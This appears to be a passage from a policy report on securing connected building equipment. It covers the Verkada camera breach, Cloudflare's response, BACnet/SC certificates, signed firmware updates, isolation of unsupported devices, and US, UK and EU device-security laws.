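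The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that the hacker had access to more than 150,000 live Verkada cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. That is about ten times as many as CameraSwarm's operator took over in five weeks, and the hacker did it without scanning or password guessing. Customers could have done little to prevent it. Verkada's chief executive said the stolen credentials bypassed the company's authorisation system, including two-factor authentication, BGR reported.

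The intruders used only a small part of this access. Verkada counted 97 affected customers out of about 6,000, and found that the intruders received live images, including thumbnails, from at most 4,530 cameras, or 3% of those they could have opened. Verkada estimated the median viewing time at four minutes. The intruders may also have seen door access data, including badge credentials, for eight customers.

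These are the company's own figures, and it admits that its logs were too limited to show exactly how much live video the intruders saw. But a gap between 150,000 and 4,530 is plausible, because people can look at only a limited number of screens in a day. An AI agent that can interpret images would not have the same limit, and could go through all the cameras and report which ones showed a safe, a drug cabinet or a password on a whiteboard.

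Central management also made the repair much faster. Verkada cut off the intruders within two hours of learning about them, restarted all its customers' devices, and checked their firmware for changes. Many Hikvision owners, by contrast, had still not installed the 2021 fix ten months later. A cloud vendor's customers face fewer small break-ins, but they share the risk of a rare, very large one. Nobody seems to have measured which of these does more harm over ten years.

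The $2.95 million penalty in the FTC's settlement with Verkada was a weak deterrent because it was for unlawful marketing e-mails, not the breach. The settlement also required Verkada to set up a security programme with outside audits.

Building controls are also moving to the cloud. In the *Survey Executive Summary* (2025) from ASHB, a smart-building trade association, 47% of organisations used a cloud-based BMS for most or all of their systems. A similar mistake by a cloud BMS vendor could let an intruder change the heating in thousands of buildings.

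### What the intruders reached from Cloudflare's offices

Cloudflare, one of the 2021 victims, had designed its network on the assumption that someone would get in. It used Verkada cameras in five cities, and the intruders could run commands on some of the cameras, which gave them a foothold inside its offices. Graham-Cumming (2021), in *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack*, reports that they got no further. Cloudflare does not trust a machine just because it is on the office network, so every application still checks who is connecting.

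Cloudflare's response came too late to limit the damage. The intruders first accessed the cameras at 14:51 on 8 March. Cloudflare disconnected the cameras more than 30 hours later, after a reporter had got in touch, and by then Verkada had already shut the intruders out. Cloudflare's monitoring had recorded the cameras' connections, but apparently nobody acted on the records in time.

This is encouraging, but it wasn't a hard test. The published logs show a handful of simple commands and attempts to open a few websites, including an administration page that did not exist. A patient ransomware group would have tried much more. Cloudflare also sells the design it credits. Few landlords could copy that design in full, because a heating controller can't check a security key before carrying out a command. Such equipment has to rely on the separate network to block unauthorized commands.

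### BACnet/SC

BACnet Secure Connect, or BACnet/SC, lets building controllers check who is contacting them. It was added to the BACnet standard in 2019, according to *A Protocol for the Planet*, a history of BACnet. Devices connect through a central hub and encrypt their messages with TLS, which also protects banking websites.

In BACnet/SC, each device holds a digital certificate that proves its identity and an issuer certificate that it uses to check that the other device belongs to the same building. AutomatedBuildings' *How Digital Certificates are Used in BACnet/SC* (2026) explains that both devices must pass this check before they exchange any messages. An intruder who plugs a laptop into the heating network can therefore no longer pose as a controller.

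BACnet/SC certificates don't determine what a device may do once it has joined the network. If an attacker takes over a room thermostat that has a valid certificate, the encryption will not stop it from sending commands to the cooling plant. Blocking those commands would require a separate system of permissions.

Certificates also expire. AutomatedBuildings says an IT department in a high-security environment is likely to insist on replacing them at least once a year. For a building with 200 controllers, annual renewal by hand would take about 33 hours at ten minutes per controller. Most sites use the manufacturer's own tool, which usually works only with that manufacturer's devices. If nobody renews the certificates, the controllers can no longer communicate with each other, as in Skelton's hypothetical building.

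Expelling a device is even harder because BACnet/SC networks typically do not check whether a certificate has been revoked. If one of the 200 controllers is compromised, the recommended remedy is to replace the issuer certificate and give each of the other 199 a new certificate.

Owners adopting BACnet Secure Connect (BACnet/SC) generally need new routers or hubs, but they don't have to replace every controller because a router can link the secure network to an older one. Albireo Energy's *Why BACnet SC Is Becoming the Standard for Secure Building Automation* (2026) recommends this mixed setup as practical and cheaper. Controllers on the older network still accept commands from anyone who can reach them, so an owner can advertise BACnet/SC while most of the building's equipment is unprotected. AutomatedBuildings' *Learn How BACnet Secure Connect Is Changing System Integration* (2025), a summary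 of a webinar by two suppliers, therefore lists BACnet firewalls between the two networks as a requirement. It also names installing certificates on devices as the most common practical problem.

There seems to be no public count of buildings that use BACnet/SC. Suppliers mention airports, universities, hospitals and military sites. Albireo Energy, a contractor that installs it, sees it in specifications for US defence projects. Umbelino, who has less of a commercial interest in it, says owners have been very slow to adopt the secure versions of almost every industrial protocol.

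Old equipment can't fully explain the limited use of BACnet/SC. In ASHB's survey, 44% of building management systems were less than five years old, so their owners bought them after BACnet/SC was added to the standard. The survey's respondents may have unusually new systems, since only 7% were more than ten years old. Still, many buyers could have had BACnet/SC and probably did not want the upkeep, which fits the complaints about certificates. For a small office building, putting the equipment on a separate network and in a locked cupboard will reduce exposure more than BACnet/SC would, for less money.

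### Updates, replacement dates and isolation

Automatic updates would remove much of the delay that owners cause in patching devices. The best evidence in this field is Deutsche Telekom's remote repair of its routers in 2016, although nobody compared those routers with similar ones that owners had to update by hand.

Automatic updates are safe only if the device checks where they came from. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a secret key, and the device rejects anything without a valid signature. This check would have stopped the malware that attackers sent out from Totolink's update server, provided the key was not on the same server. But the check can sometimes be switched off, and Claude found a way to do this on Schlarp's desk light in a couple of hours.

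The landlord in the example should let cameras update automatically, because a bad update would lose a few hours of video at worst. Door and heating controllers justify more caution, so the contractor can install the update on one controller, wait a few days, and then update the rest.

Some equipment has no patch available. According to figures that Umbelino quotes, 26% of public advisories came with neither a patch nor advice on reducing the risk. Owners can replace or isolate these devices and those past their end of support.

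Owners can plan replacements more easily if the purchase contract states when support ends. Suppose an office block has sixty cameras that cost $300 each, including installation, and get five years of updates. Replacing them every five years costs $3,600 a year, compared with $1,800 if the owner keeps them for ten. The extra $1,800 is modest for an office block, but the same policy for a heating system that lasts twenty years could cost more than the owner would expect to lose in an attack.

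Isolating an unsupported system is cheaper than replacing it. An unsupported recorder can stay in use if it has no internet connection and only the guards' PC can reach it. Only someone who already controls that PC or is in the building could then exploit a flaw found later. Isolation doesn't prevent every attack. A forged card could open Saflok hotel locks even though they were never on a network.

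### What the laws require

Governments have mostly put duties on manufacturers and sellers, so the rules do much less for equipment that is already on the wall.

| Rule | Applies from | Main requirement | Equipment already installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's connected-device law | 1 January 2020 | A unique password, or a new one at first use | Not covered |
| Britain's product security law | 29 April 2024 | No shared default passwords, and a stated support period | Not covered |
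| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | A warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw | Covered |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | Secure design, and normally at least five years of security updates | Covered only if substantially modified |
| US limits on Hikvision and Dahua | November 2022 (new models), 16 July 2026 (older ones) | No new approvals, and no import or marketing for listed uses | Owners may keep using it |

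#### Passwords

California and Britain both let a manufacturer choose between giving every device its own password and making the owner set one. Dahua makes owners set a password, but CameraSwarm's operator could still guess thousands of them. A random password printed on each camera would have prevented this, at least until an installer replaced it with one they reuse everywhere.

Britain's law covers only products consumers are likely to buy, so it may not apply to door controllers sold only to businesses. No one has published a count of hijacked devices before and after either law. Hikvision's password requirement is older than both laws, so they can't explain its low rate of open feeds.

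#### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Manufacturers submit both through a single website launched by ENISA (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The rule covers a wide range of hardware and software, including baby monitors and smartwatches (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*). Unlike the Act's other duties, it also applies to products sold before it took effect.

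The reports go first to a national response team, which passes them on to the other countries where the product is sold. The team may delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users, but a camera maker that sells through installers may not know who those users are.

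The reporting rule would have helped most in cases like Dahua's, where CISA warned of attacks years after the fix. It helps less when nobody notices the attack, because manufacturers have to report only after they become aware of it. In the CMS.exe cases, the camera program kept no logs and had no identifiable maker. The rule also sets no deadline for fixing a flaw. The final report is due within 14 days of a remedy becoming available, however long the remedy takes.

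The main duties could change more. From December 2027, manufacturers are due to provide security updates for as long as people can be expected to use a product, normally for at least five years. If regulators insist on a realistic estimate, the maker of a heating controller would have to plan for much longer than that. But the duties don't cover a controller installed in 2026, which could still be running in 2046.

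#### US limits on Hikvision and Dahua

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves electronic equipment for sale, put Hikvision's and Dahua's cameras on its list of security risks in March 2021. It stopped approving new models in November 2022, but shops could keep selling models it had already approved. FCC rules of October 2025 created a procedure for stopping those sales, and the agency used it in June 2026.

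Under the FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026), the resulting ban applies to these cameras only when they are sold for public safety, government buildings and other national security purposes, because the Covered List names them only for certain uses. The FCC suspended the part on critical infrastructure until it has a new definition of the term, because a court threw out the old one in 2024. A distributor can apparently still import an older Hikvision model for an ordinary office lobby. Some accounts make the ban sound total, such as Element's *FCC Covered List*, a testing laboratory's guide, which says the listed companies' equipment "may no longer be imported or marketed".

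The ban lets owners keep the cameras they have installed, but it could make them harder to maintain. Element warns that a replacement part counts as a product, so an owner may be unable to buy the same model when a camera fails. The FCC declined to compensate owners who then have to replace a whole system.

Element interprets a late 2025 rule change as excluding listed products from the procedure for modifying approved equipment, which could block even security patches. The FCC has granted waivers for drones and routers until at least 2029, but they don't cover cameras. If Element is right, a rule meant to make US networks safer could leave Hikvision and Dahua owners without fixes for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

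The FCC based its decision on foreign governments' influence over the manufacturers, not on a comparison of their firmware with that of other companies. These brands also raise practical concerns. The FBI's *HiatusRAT Actors Targeting Web Cameras and DVRs* (2024) describes attackers scanning for Chinese-branded cameras, though attackers exploit other brands too.

### Reaching the equipment that is already installed

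Internet providers can act on old equipment that product laws don't cover. Umbelino argues that they should watch for exposed building and industrial controls on their networks and tell the affected customers. Unlike a researcher, the provider can look up who pays for the line.

Warnings from researchers have had little effect, but Umbelino's figures for Belgium are more encouraging. Between the first and second halves of 2025, the number of exposed KNX addresses there fell by 50% and the number of Niagara addresses by 16%, which he considers consistent with a deliberate clean-up. But exposed BACnet addresses rose by 80% over the same period, and he advises treating changes in a single protocol only as suggestive. If someone in Belgium did organise a clean-up, other countries would learn more from how they reached the owners than from another count of exposed devices.
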